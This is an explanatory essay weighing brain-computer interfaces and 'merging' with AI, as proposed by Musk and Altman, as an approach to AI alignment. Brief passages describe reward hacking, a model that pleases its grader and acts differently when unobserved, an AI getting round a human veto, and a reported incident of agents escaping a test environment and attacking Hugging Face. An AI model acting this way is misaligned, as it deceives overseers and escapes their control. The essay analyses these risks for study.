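# Brain-computer interfaces and merging with machines as a way to align AI

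## What brain-computer interfaces do and what the alignment problem is

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into signals for a computer, stimulates the brain with signals from a computer, or does both. Researchers build BCIs mainly for people who cannot move or speak. The alignment problem is how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what people want it to pursue, including when they cannot check its work. Elon Musk, co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, have both suggested that people could keep control of their future by connecting their brains to machines smarter than they are.

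### How an interface works

A computer science professor coined the term "brain-computer interface" (BCI) in the early 1970s, and a patient with total paralysis became the first person to receive an implanted BCI in the late 1990s. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, gives these dates and notes that experts still disagree about the definition. Some count only devices that let a person control something with brain signals. Others include devices that stimulate the brain, and only this broader definition would cover merging with an AI.

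Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate in brief electrical pulses. The motor cortex is the strip of brain surface that sends commands towards the muscles. When a person tries to move a hand, neurons there change how often they fire, even if injury or disease stops the command from reaching the muscles. A BCI for a paralysed person picks up the command before the point where it is blocked.

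An electrode close to the cells registers their pulses as small changes in voltage. A computer cuts the recording into short slices and reduces each slice to a few numbers per electrode, such as a count of pulses. Software called a decoder then translates this activity into words, movements or choices. For a cursor, the simplest decoder is a weighted sum. It multiplies the count from each electrode by a weight, which represents how strongly the cells there favour rightward movement, and adds the products to get the cursor's speed to the right. A second set of weights gives its speed upwards. Nobody knows the weights in advance, so the user has to supply examples. Dennis DeGray, a paralysed volunteer whom Regalado profiled in *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, began each day by imagining simple movements, such as drawing a circle, to recalibrate the software that matched his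 brain activity to movements.

Speech needs a more elaborate decoder. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that drives speech. As he tries to talk, a neural network converts the activity there into probabilities for the sounds of English every 80 milliseconds. A language model (here, software that rates how likely a string of words is) then finds the most probable sentence using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time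 job.

The text on the screen is an estimate based partly on the activity of his neurons and partly on what English sentences usually look like. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% came out exactly right and he corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% "mostly correct", including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A wrong estimate can still be fluent English, in which case only the user knows it is wrong.

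The device reads only the man's attempts to speak, not opinions he makes no effort to voice. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emphasizes this limit in defending speech implants, which it compares to the repair of a broken wire between intention and action. Brain decoding is not always limited to attempted speech, however. The essay recounts that other researchers have reconstructed heard or imagined language from brain scans, though their volunteers could spoil the decoding by thinking about something else.

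The user watches what the decoder does and adjusts. Engineers used to choose decoders by how well they predicted movement from stored recordings, but better predictions often made little difference in live use, where a person sees the errors and corrects them. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews experiments that deliberately altered the decoder, for instance by rotating its output so that the cursor moved at an angle to the intended direction. Subjects compensated within tens to hundreds of attempts, largely by aiming in a different direction. When the new decoder required combinations of firing that the neurons did not normally produce, learning took days. With long practice, neurons that feed the decoder come to behave differently from immediate neighbours that do not.

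The man with ALS also changed his habits. He first tried to speak aloud, then switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring. The software kept recalibrating in the background to follow slow shifts in his neural activity. In a working BCI, then, the user and the software adjust to each other.

### Reading, writing and surgery

Everything described so far is reading, which means recording neural activity. Writing means stimulating neurons to put information in. Speech implants only read, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out. The most direct way to write is intracortical microstimulation, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* as activating particular groups of neurons through tiny electrodes in the cortex.

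The clearest example is touch. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with paralysis of all four limbs adjusted the stimulation of their own touch cortex until it suited a virtual object they could see, without knowing which settings they were changing. Later, without seeing the objects, they matched the sensations to them more often than chance would predict. They confused two objects more often the more alike the objects would have felt. Deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for the tremor of Parkinson's disease, is a cruder way of writing to the brain. It sends pulses into a deep region to steady its activity, and newer versions detect a marker of the symptoms and adjust the pulses to match. These devices deliver sensations or regulate a circuit, but none has put a sentence, a fact or a plan into anyone's mind.

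How well a device can read neurons depends heavily on how close it gets to them, and getting close takes surgery. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can detect the pulses of single neurons. To place them, a surgeon must open the skull and the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, with a small risk of infection and tissue damage, according to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*. Jaimie Henderson, the neurosurgeon who operated on DeGray, told Regalado that the chance of infection was 3% to 5%. Neuralink's implant also penetrates the cortex. A robot inserts its flexible threads, and the device remains investigational, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

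Electrodes can also lie on the brain's surface without entering it. A surface grid covers more of the brain than a penetrating array but records a coarser signal, since each contact blends the activity of many cells (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*). NEO, an implant that China's regulator approved for sale in March 2026, sits further out, on the outside of the dura, and has eight sensors (Dhawan, 2026, *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*). It lets people with spinal injuries close an air-powered glove around a cup. This is much more limited than speech, but it requires no electrodes in the brain tissue.

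Electrodes can also reach the brain through blood vessels. The Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, is threaded by catheter from a vein in the neck to a large vein between the two halves of the brain, without opening the skull. It can record only from tissue alongside that vein, where the motor cortex mostly controls the feet. In *Measuring motor intent for BCI control*, Chetty, Bennett and colleagues (2026) recorded from a Stentrode and a scalp cap at the same time in one man with ALS. The tube's centre line lies on average 6.1 mm from the cortex, compared with roughly 14 to 20 mm for scalp electrodes, and the Stentrode generally picked up a stronger response to attempted movement in some frequency bands. Neither device could reliably distinguish his left ankle from his right. The comparison is preliminary, because it involved a single participant and the paper lists Synchron, the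 Stentrode's maker, among its authors' affiliations.

Scalp caps use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through skin and bone. They are cheap and safe enough for studies with thousands of people. But the skull weakens and blurs the signal, and blinks or a clenched jaw can mask it.

Ultrasound is harder to place in this ordering because reading and writing with it are at different stages. It reads brain activity by tracking changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity. Yin and Tu (2026) point out in *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation* that the human studies which mapped activity during a task relied on people who already had a surgical window in the skull that lets sound through. Focused ultrasound can write to the brain by altering activity deep inside it through intact bone. But bone weakens the beam and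 shifts its focus by an amount that varies between people, and researchers have not yet established how the stimulation works. No system ready for human use yet combines reading and writing.

### Why alignment is hard

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system produces outputs, something scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. One difficulty is giving the system the right goal. Suppose a firm wants an AI system that writes working software, and scores it by whether the software passes a set of tests. Software that merely recognises the tests and returns the expected answers will score as well as software that works, so the firm can end up rewarding the system for writing software that doesn't work.

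A better score narrows this gap but does not close it, because any finite set of examples is compatible with more than one aim. A system that has learned to help people and one that has learned to please its grader might behave identically throughout training. They would behave differently later, when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

The other difficulty is oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, judge and correct what a system does. People can sometimes oversee a system more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. But much valuable work is not so easy to check. A reviewer who cannot follow a hundred thousand lines of code, or trace the consequences of an economic plan over forty years, has to go by whether it looks right. If her approval is also the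 training score, training favours work that looks right, whether or not it is.

The worst case is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller 2025). Erler and Müller mostly set that prospect aside as unlikely in the near term. Advocates of merging have to consider it, because merging is supposed to help people keep up with superhuman AI.

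These two difficulties make each other worse. People can't be certain of the goal, so they have much more to check, and because they can't check everything, they may miss a wrong goal and never get the chance to correct it.

Engineers can read every number in a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, without learning why it gave a particular answer. A network consists largely of weighted sums like those in the cursor decoder, stacked in layers with a simple extra operation between one layer and the next. The cursor decoder might have a few hundred weights, each with a fairly plain meaning, such as that activity at one electrode pushes the cursor to the right. A large AI model has billions, and no person chooses their values. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting them slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. The resulting weights are hard to interpret because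 each takes part in a great many unrelated computations, and whatever corresponds to a concept or a reason is usually spread across a large number of them. Interpretability research tries to translate networks' inner workings into terms people understand, and has so far succeeded only in part. Implants have the same problem on a small scale. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that where a deep network controls brain stimulation, neither patient nor clinician can inspect why it made a given decision.

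### Three ways interfaces might matter

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long, drawing on an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg, sorted the possible uses of BCIs for AI safety into three groups: enhancement, merging and aid to alignment. Enhancement would give people new senses or better cognition. Experimenters have already fitted rats with an implant that lets them detect infrared light, and a person with a comparable gain in memory or reasoning might oversee AI better. Merging would combine a person and an AI into one system. For example, an implant could pass someone's half-formed question to an AI and return the answer among her own thoughts. Aid to alignment keeps the AI separate from the person and uses the interface to learn about people. For instance, a volunteer could rate a chatbot's answers while wearing a cap that records how her brain reacts.

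Enhancement is mostly relevant to the difficulty of checking an AI, and brain data is mostly relevant to the difficulty of giving it the right goals. Merging is more ambitious, because its advocates hope it will remove the separation between people and AI that seems to cause both difficulties.

The technical demands differ too. Long assumed that enhancement and merging would both require writing to the brain as well as reading from it. He thought significant enhancement or anything like a merger would need breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery, not just improvements to existing methods. Using brain data to align a separate AI would require only reading. He thought devices worn outside the skull might already be good enough for that, though he was unsure how detailed a signal the methods would require.

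## The proposal that faster links let people keep control of their future

Musk and Altman have made the case for merging piecemeal, in interviews and a blog post, and each relies on only some of it. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI that is far more intelligent than they are.
2. Two kinds of being that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one can have it, and humans and superhuman AI will both want to be dominant.
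3. People lose influence over AI because they communicate too slowly.
4. A brain-computer interface removes that limit.
5. If everyone who wants an interface can have one, no separate AI rules over people, and neither does a dictator who controls one.
6. Therefore people should merge with AI.

Both men think superhuman AI is coming. Altman makes the claim about conflict, while the claims about slow communication and wide access are mostly Musk's. The conclusion also assumes that humans ought to stay in charge, which not everyone in the industry believes. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1987 looked forward to machines that people could proudly call their descendants. Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of discriminating by species for wanting to preserve humanity alongside a superior machine intelligence.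 According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), Musk says he started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because of this quarrel.

### How Musk's case changed

In September 2016 Altman interviewed Musk for Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran (*Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, 2016). Musk was mainly worried that someone would misuse AI, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it. He thought this was a more immediate danger than an AI developing aims of its own. He wanted AI spread so widely that no company or small group controlled it, and he said this was why he, Altman and others had started OpenAI. He also wanted a link between AI and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with much higher bandwidth (the amount of information it can carry per second).

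Musk argued by analogy that a faster link would make AI safer. The limbic system, a set of older brain regions that he associates with instinct, sometimes disagrees with the cortex, which does the planning. He said the two mostly work well together and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. He regards phones and computers as a third layer of the same person, held back only by a slow connection. With a faster connection, the person would become a symbiosis of human and AI. If anyone who wants this can have it, he argued, nobody need fear an evil dictator AI, "because we are the AI, collectively". He called this a prediction and the best alternative he could think of, rather than something he advocated. A few months earlier, at a technology event called the Code Conference, he had suggested such a layer as a way to keep people from becoming something like pets, according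 to Digital Trends.

If spreading AI widely protects people from a dictator who would otherwise control the only powerful system, it can do so through ordinary screens and keyboards. The brain link therefore needs a separate justification, and Musk increasingly cited its speed.

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a Life magazine story about the company's first patient. Citing Musk's interview with the website Wait But Why, Fortune (2017) reported in April 2017 that he hoped to sell a product for severe brain injuries within about four years and thought people would eventually need implants to keep up with AI. The first volunteer received an implant in January 2024. On Wait But Why, Tim Urban described a linked AI that would feel like part of oneself. At a summit in Dubai, Musk said the merger was mostly about bandwidth, "particularly output" (Teslarati, *Elon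 Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*).

By 2024 Musk had a different argument, which he gave in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Even a benign AI would communicate so much faster than people that waiting for them to speak would be "like talking to a tree". It would have trouble learning what people want, just as a person has trouble finding out how to make a houseplant happy. He thought slow human output would therefore weaken the connection between AI and what he called collective human will, and faster output would strengthen it. He also suggested that humans might serve the AI as a "source of will", much as the limbic system supplies wants that the cortex, now helped by computers, works to satisfy.

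This is a smaller claim than the one Musk made in 2016. Someone who worries about a houseplant's happiness already cares about the plant, and if it could communicate better, they would only learn how to help it. A faster link could likewise help an AI that already wants to serve people, but it gives an indifferent AI no reason to listen. Musk was also more cautious this time, saying the interface might help with AI safety but declining to call it "some panacea". He acknowledged that slow speech may do people good, because fitting a thought into a few words forces them to work out what matters in it.

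In January 2026 Musk was still presenting Neuralink as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI, as Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*. Later that year he sounded gloomier about whether humans could keep control. He told The Economist that if AI is further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the apes staying in charge, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026). In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and added, "So I hope the AI is nice to us" (Semana, *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*). On 22 November he announced that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there is still no car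 that can drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

Around the start of December, on a podcast from the magazine Tablet, Musk rejected the idea that humanity is just a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He had worried about this since at least 2014, when he tweeted about it, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his reasoning in 2026. He argued that humans are civilisation's safety net because they have shown that they can survive on Earth, whereas digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable.

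Reports of these autumn conversations give two remedies from Musk. One is to put more hopeful stories about AI online, since AI systems train on what is there. The other, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), is to build American values of free thought and action into AI. Vedomosti's summary of the Tablet interview mentions brain interfaces only as a way to make simulated worlds feel real. Musk may well still hope to merge with machines, but a faster link would not change the ratio he gave Isaacson. A person joined to a million times as much digital intelligence would supply about a millionth of the total.

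### Altman and Merge Labs

It was Altman who remarked in the 2016 interview that humans are so slow, but speed is not part of his own argument for merging in the 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He wrote that the merge had begun a few years earlier, and that phones already told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. He said it could take many forms, from putting electrodes in people's brains to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected that separate species would otherwise fight for dominance. Without a merge, he thought people might serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade out.

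If close friendship with a chatbot counts as a merge, people can merge without a brain-computer interface, and the premises about slow communication become irrelevant. Altman's evidence that the merge has begun is also hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping control. In all his examples, software steers people, and he admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. He distinguished a successful merge from other outcomes, but said little about what success would look like beyond one team whose members all care about each other.

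The blogger Alex Hudson replied that month that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. Hudson (2017) thus suggested that the proposal might be circular, because if a superior AI is willing to share its future with humans, much of the danger is already gone. Altman could answer that people don't need a superior AI's permission if the merging starts while machines are weak, as he believes it did. But that helps only if people still have a say once the AI has become much stronger.

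Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is less urgent. TechRadar quotes his view that the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes people's, comes bit by bit while "the merge happens slowly". By July 2026 he thought it was under way and expected superintelligence to be hugely positive, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 he had posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with his 2017 post.

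By then Altman had also co-founded an interface company, Merge Labs, which emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* lists his co-founders as the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the scientists Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. They want to reach many more neurons than present implants do, with less invasive hardware. Their first line of research combines ultrasound with proteins that would fuse with neurons and make neural activity easier to detect. They have not said how they would get the proteins into the brain, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through it. The company plans to start with medical trials and eventually make a product that as many people as possible can use.

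The founders and their main backer talk mostly about usefulness. Blania told Core Memory that if very capable AI is coming, people will have to find ways to use it to imagine more and understand things better. He considers a device that helps with this as important as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people can express intent more directly, and that interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. The announcement doesn't mention conflict between species, dictators or keeping control of AI.

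An investment announcement is unlikely to discuss such things, so their absence is only weak evidence that Altman has changed his mind, and the company's name suggests that he hasn't entirely. Still, OpenAI has not given the survival argument as its reason for investing. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (October 2026) noted that Merge had not publicly detailed its planned clinical or commercial applications.

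Other advocates argued in 2026 from convenience or competition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, now advises Subsense, a start-up that hopes to reach the brain with inhaled nanoparticles. He considers smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, looks forward to AI as an extension of oneself instead of a brilliant co-worker one struggles to keep up with. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference that people will resist brain chips for a while and then give in, because they will struggle to compete with colleagues who have them, according to an account of his talk reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society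 (2026). Phoenix's prediction doesn't depend on what an AI would want, but it gives no reason to think that people who get the chips will be safer.

### Whether superhuman AI is inevitable

Altman based the first premise on the generalisation that a scientific advance eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it. He also thought it arrogant to assume that people will never build anything smarter than themselves. He may be right on both counts, but this would only show that superhuman AI is likely to come at some point. The case for merging also depends on AI arriving on a schedule that people cannot influence, since with enough time they might find a better protection or decide not to build the most dangerous systems.

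In the interview where he proposed merging, Musk told Altman that people are wrong to assume technology improves automatically. The United States put people on the moon in 1969, he said, but later had a space shuttle that could only reach low orbit, and then retired the shuttle. He also said that the Egyptians forgot how to build pyramids. In his view, technology improves only "if smart people work like crazy to make it better". If that is true of rockets, it is presumably true of AI, and the people developing AI could work on something else.

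Defenders of inevitability can reply that big aerospace companies had little interest in radical innovation, as Musk complained, whereas each AI company fears that a rival will get there first. They can add that a company that stops would lose its place and barely delay the outcome. This is a better argument than Altman's, but it only concerns what a company can achieve alone. A rule binding all the rivals would remove much of each one's reason to continue.

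Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay that favours merging, argues against such a rule because enforcing it would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. Since anyone can copy software endlessly for free, governments would have to commit to using violence anywhere in the world to police hard limits. Alternatively, they could put every AI data centre under a global authority, or destroy them all. The essay predicts that people will accept the risk of AI without hard limits, at least for now, and that augmenting their brains is probably the only way they will keep up.

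That is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one to a slowdown. Copying a finished model is easy, but training a more capable one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large buildings, which governments can monitor without searching personal computers. Altman himself wrote that nothing had surprised him more at OpenAI than how closely AI breakthroughs follow increases in computing power. Rival governments might refuse to agree to a slowdown, or might cheat. But his post ends by calling for worldwide coordination on the merge, and anyone who thinks that is possible should explain why coordinating on a slowdown isn't.

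Some of the people building advanced AI have begun to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it is arriving, but he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his post and Representative Yassamin Ansari's demand for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang is also open to brain implants. In January, Olson reported that he wanted to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar could augment their intelligence. Statements like his are easy to make, and his own company is trying to build superintelligence, so they are poor evidence that a slowdown will happen. Superhuman AI still seems likely enough to prepare for, and a slowdown would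 give every kind of preparation more time, including work on implants.

### Whether humans and AI must come into conflict

Altman's second premise is that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. MIT Technology Review reported that he told a London audience that AIs and humans both wanting to be the dominant species would be "a recipe for conflict every time". Two species can't both be dominant, so this example rules out sharing by definition. His prediction of conflict then depends on whether an AI would want dominance, and *The Merge* offers no argument that it would.

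Bostrom and others have argued that an AI with an ordinary aim might seek power as a means to it, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and hard to achieve after being switched off. An incident in July 2026 lends this some support. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents were trying to complete a task people had assigned, not pursuing goals they had set themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. If Jackson is right, Altman's premise is too narrow as well as under-argued, because an AI can come into conflict with people without wanting to be dominant.

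Even parties that want the same scarce thing need not fight over it. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100 units. The AI would have a 90% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 5 units by fighting. On average, the AI would get 90 − 5 = 85 units from a fight, and humanity would get 10 − 5 = 5. Any peaceful division that gives the AI more than 85 units and less than 95 is better for both. Humanity would get only between 5 and 15 units, but it would survive without merging.

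The bargain gets worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI is nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it has no reason to leave people more than a very small share. An AI whose power is growing also can't easily convince anyone that it will honour today's division once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead the weaker side to attack while it still has a chance.

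Trade has a similar weakness. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from exchange even if one of them is better at everything, because that party's time is limited. An AI that is a thousand times better than people at research but only twice as good at mending power lines might do research and pay people to mend the lines. Although the principle guarantees that some exchange benefits both sides, it doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. It also assumes that the AI can't simply take what people have, as humans take forest from chimpanzees.

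Musk has a gentler picture of unequal species. On the Tablet podcast, he explained why aliens might not visit by comparing them to travellers who look at an island of chimpanzees and sail on, 凤凰网 reports. The travellers avoid conflict because they have somewhere else to go, but an AI that runs in data centres on Earth might want the planet's land and electricity.

Law protects the weak from the strong only where someone can enforce it. Humans could enforce laws against AIs not much more capable than themselves, and perhaps against stronger ones if several AIs kept each other in check. Musk has proposed a similar check among companies, in which a lab's competitors would get about a week to test a far more powerful model for harmful behaviour before its release, according to Infobae. The scheme uses the labs' distrust of each other and requires no surgery. It would miss a harmful model that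 behaved well for the week, and if AIs did the checking, they might reach agreement more easily with each other than with people.

Aligning AI by other means would prevent the conflict. If an AI cares how people fare and has no wish to dominate them, Altman's condition for conflict isn't met. He hoped a merge would create a team whose members care about everyone's well-being, but an AI could belong to such a team without being connected to anyone's brain. Musk's plan to build American values into AI is an attempt at this kind of alignment.

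Advocates of merging can answer that nobody yet knows how to align a superhuman AI, so people should have a second protection in case alignment fails. That is reasonable, and it fits the modest claim Musk made in 2024. But the second protection must not fail for the same reason as the first, and if the AI in a merged system has the wrong aims, the interface gives it direct access to a human brain. Advocates can also return to Musk's 2016 fear, since an AI aligned only with its owner does not protect other people from that owner and could make a dictator impossible to remove. Spreading AI widely might reduce that danger, but it does not require connecting AI to people's brains.

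## Different arrangements that are called merging

So far, "merging" has meant both the close friendship with a chatbot that Altman describes and the extra layer of the brain that Musk describes. In 2021 the pseudonymous blogger niplav complained in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that the idea was underspecified. niplav had looked for a clear published explanation of how people would merge with AI, or why that would make AI safer, and found none. niplav also found it worrying that someone had built a whole company on the idea. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the complaint is fair. The word covers at least five arrangements, which differ in where decisions are made.

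Suppose Ines manages a pension fund. An AI proposes investing $100 million in an undersea power cable, and it estimates an 80% chance that the money will double and a 20% chance that the fund will lose it all. Someone or something has to approve or reject the proposal.

### A faster link between two agents

In the simplest arrangement, an implant connects Ines's brain to an AI that she could also use through a keyboard. She thinks her questions instead of typing them, and the answers arrive among her thoughts. Ines and the AI are still separate agents with their own aims, and Ines makes the decision. The link succeeds if she decides as well as she would have after much longer at the keyboard.

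A person linked to an AI might not feel that there are two agents. In a passage that niplav quotes, Tim Urban imagined that someone who got an answer from a linked AI would say "Aha! I got it", and that a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal debate. But a thought that feels like the person's own may still have come from the AI. If the AI has misjudged the cable, Ines gets the same bad advice as before, and she may be slower to question it because it seems to be her own hunch.

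In niplav's view, most proposals for merging amount to this arrangement. A person at a keyboard can probably do everything a person with an implant can, such as giving an AI feedback or studying its network, only more slowly. And a fixed gain in speed soon stops being enough. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, and the AI then becomes twice as capable, supervision is no easier than before. This is a good argument against relying on a faster link for long, but a weaker one against using one at all, since a fixed gain can matter when there is a deadline. If Ines has an hour to decide and the checks take ninety minutes, doubling her speed would let her finish them in time.

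### A person as part of an AI system

The AI could instead ask Ines only what she wants and make the decision itself. It would show her possible outcomes, the interface would measure how desirable she found each one, and the AI would look for the plan most likely to bring about the outcomes she rated highest. It would succeed if it chose what she would have chosen if she had known everything it knew.

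Say she rates a doubled investment at +10 and a total loss at −50, because many of the pensioners have no other income. On the AI's estimates, the plan scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the AI rejects it. If the AI wrongly put the chance of a loss at 10%, the plan would score 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, and the AI would go ahead. Her ratings are the same in both cases, so reading her wishes perfectly would not protect the pensioners from a bad forecast.

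There may also be no complete set of wishes to read. niplav doubts that the brain keeps final values separate from plans and habits in a form that an AI could use. Ines might recoil from the cable because she fears for the pensioners or because it reminds her of a project that once embarrassed her, and measuring how strongly she recoils would not show which. Typed ratings have the same weakness. Whether brain signals would make a better training reward is an empirical question.

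A person could also do one of the AI's jobs. niplav's main example is long-term planning, which may be the part of an AI system most likely to produce harmful plans. The builders would remove that part and have a person with an interface do the planning, leaving short-term tasks to the AI. Ines would decide what the fund should own over the next thirty years, including whether it should own cables at all, and the AI would negotiate prices and schedule payments. Or, if the builders didn't want an AI that understands human psychology, people could predict how other people will behave. The arrangement succeeds if the AI can't do the missing job itself and the person does it well enough for the system to be worth using.

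Both conditions are hard to meet. A large network's abilities are spread across its weights, so an engineer can't simply remove the planning part. The person also becomes the slowest component. If Ines needs two days for the strategy and the AI needs one hour for everything else, making the AI a hundred times faster cuts the total only from 49 hours to just over 48. niplav expects systems with a human part would eventually lose out to systems without one.

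A veto takes much less of Ines's time. The AI draws up the plan and carries it out unless she stops it. For this to work, she has to stop the plans she would reject if she understood them, and the AI has to let her. Unlike an AI that lacks a planner and needs a person to fill that role, this AI would work just as well without her, so it has a reason to get round her if its aims differ from hers. A stop button on a screen would also give her a veto, but niplav suggests that a brain-computer interface might let her follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and catch a bad step before it becomes a plan. She would have to be able to understand that reasoning.

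### An extension that works like brain tissue

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), which is about joining and copying minds rather than aligning AI, describes the arrangement closest to Musk's extra layer. It proposes an exocortex, an artificial extension that would work with the brain as smoothly as the parts of the brain work with each other. Some of Ines's thinking would happen in the exocortex, without her having to consult it. Sotala and Valpola expect that this wouldn't feel like anything in particular, since people can't tell which part of their brain is doing the thinking. The brain and the extension would decide about the cable together. The arrangement would succeed if the result was one person, still recognisably Ines, who thought better than before.

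The proposal makes three assumptions about the cortex. The first is that all its areas run variations of one general procedure, so engineers would need to copy only that. The second is that scientists already understand this procedure fairly well, including how it produces attention. The third is that the cortex can move information between areas, as it seems to do when memories formed in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, gradually settle in the cortex.

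Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory of attention called biased competition. An area of cortex often has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour some of them over others. The interpretation with the most support wins and then supports matching interpretations elsewhere, until much of the cortex represents the same object or event. Suppose the extension represents the cable snapping in a storm while the rest of Ines's cortex represents the profits. If there are enough connections, either can change which interpretation wins in the other, and she ends up thinking about only one of the two. The signals would mean nothing to her at first, because the brain and the extension would have to learn from experience which activity in one goes with which in the other. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least days, and more likely months or years.

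Sotala and Valpola's best evidence for a general procedure is that the cortex adapts to unfamiliar input. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals into the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive images as patterns of touch on the tongue feel a tickle at first, and later something more like sight. These experiments show that the cortex can learn to use new signals, but they don't show that a machine could contribute memories or judgements. The adult brain is also less flexible than a child's. An adult who loses the cortical area for colour vision may stay colour-blind, whereas a young child with the same damage would most likely recover. Sotala and Valpola suggest adding fresh areas to the exocortex so that at least the artificial side could keep learning, and they admit that they skip many details of how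 to build it.

The number of connections is a more obvious obstacle. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, has 200 to 250 million connections. Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take a similar number, "probably at least millions". Neuralink's present implant has about a thousand electrodes, roughly ten times as many as the 96-electrode array they cited from 2006. It would need about a thousand times as many to reach one million, and at least 200,000 times as many to match the callosum.

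These ratios are only a rough guide, because an electrode is not equivalent to a nerve fibre. One electrode can pick up several neurons, and cochlear implants with 16 to 22 electrodes allow many deaf people to understand speech. Zohny and Savulescu (2024) point out in *When Two Become One* that people born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, apparently because their brains learn to use other routes. But those brains have had a lifetime to adapt. A cochlear implant only has to deliver sound, and nobody knows how many connections a judgement would need.

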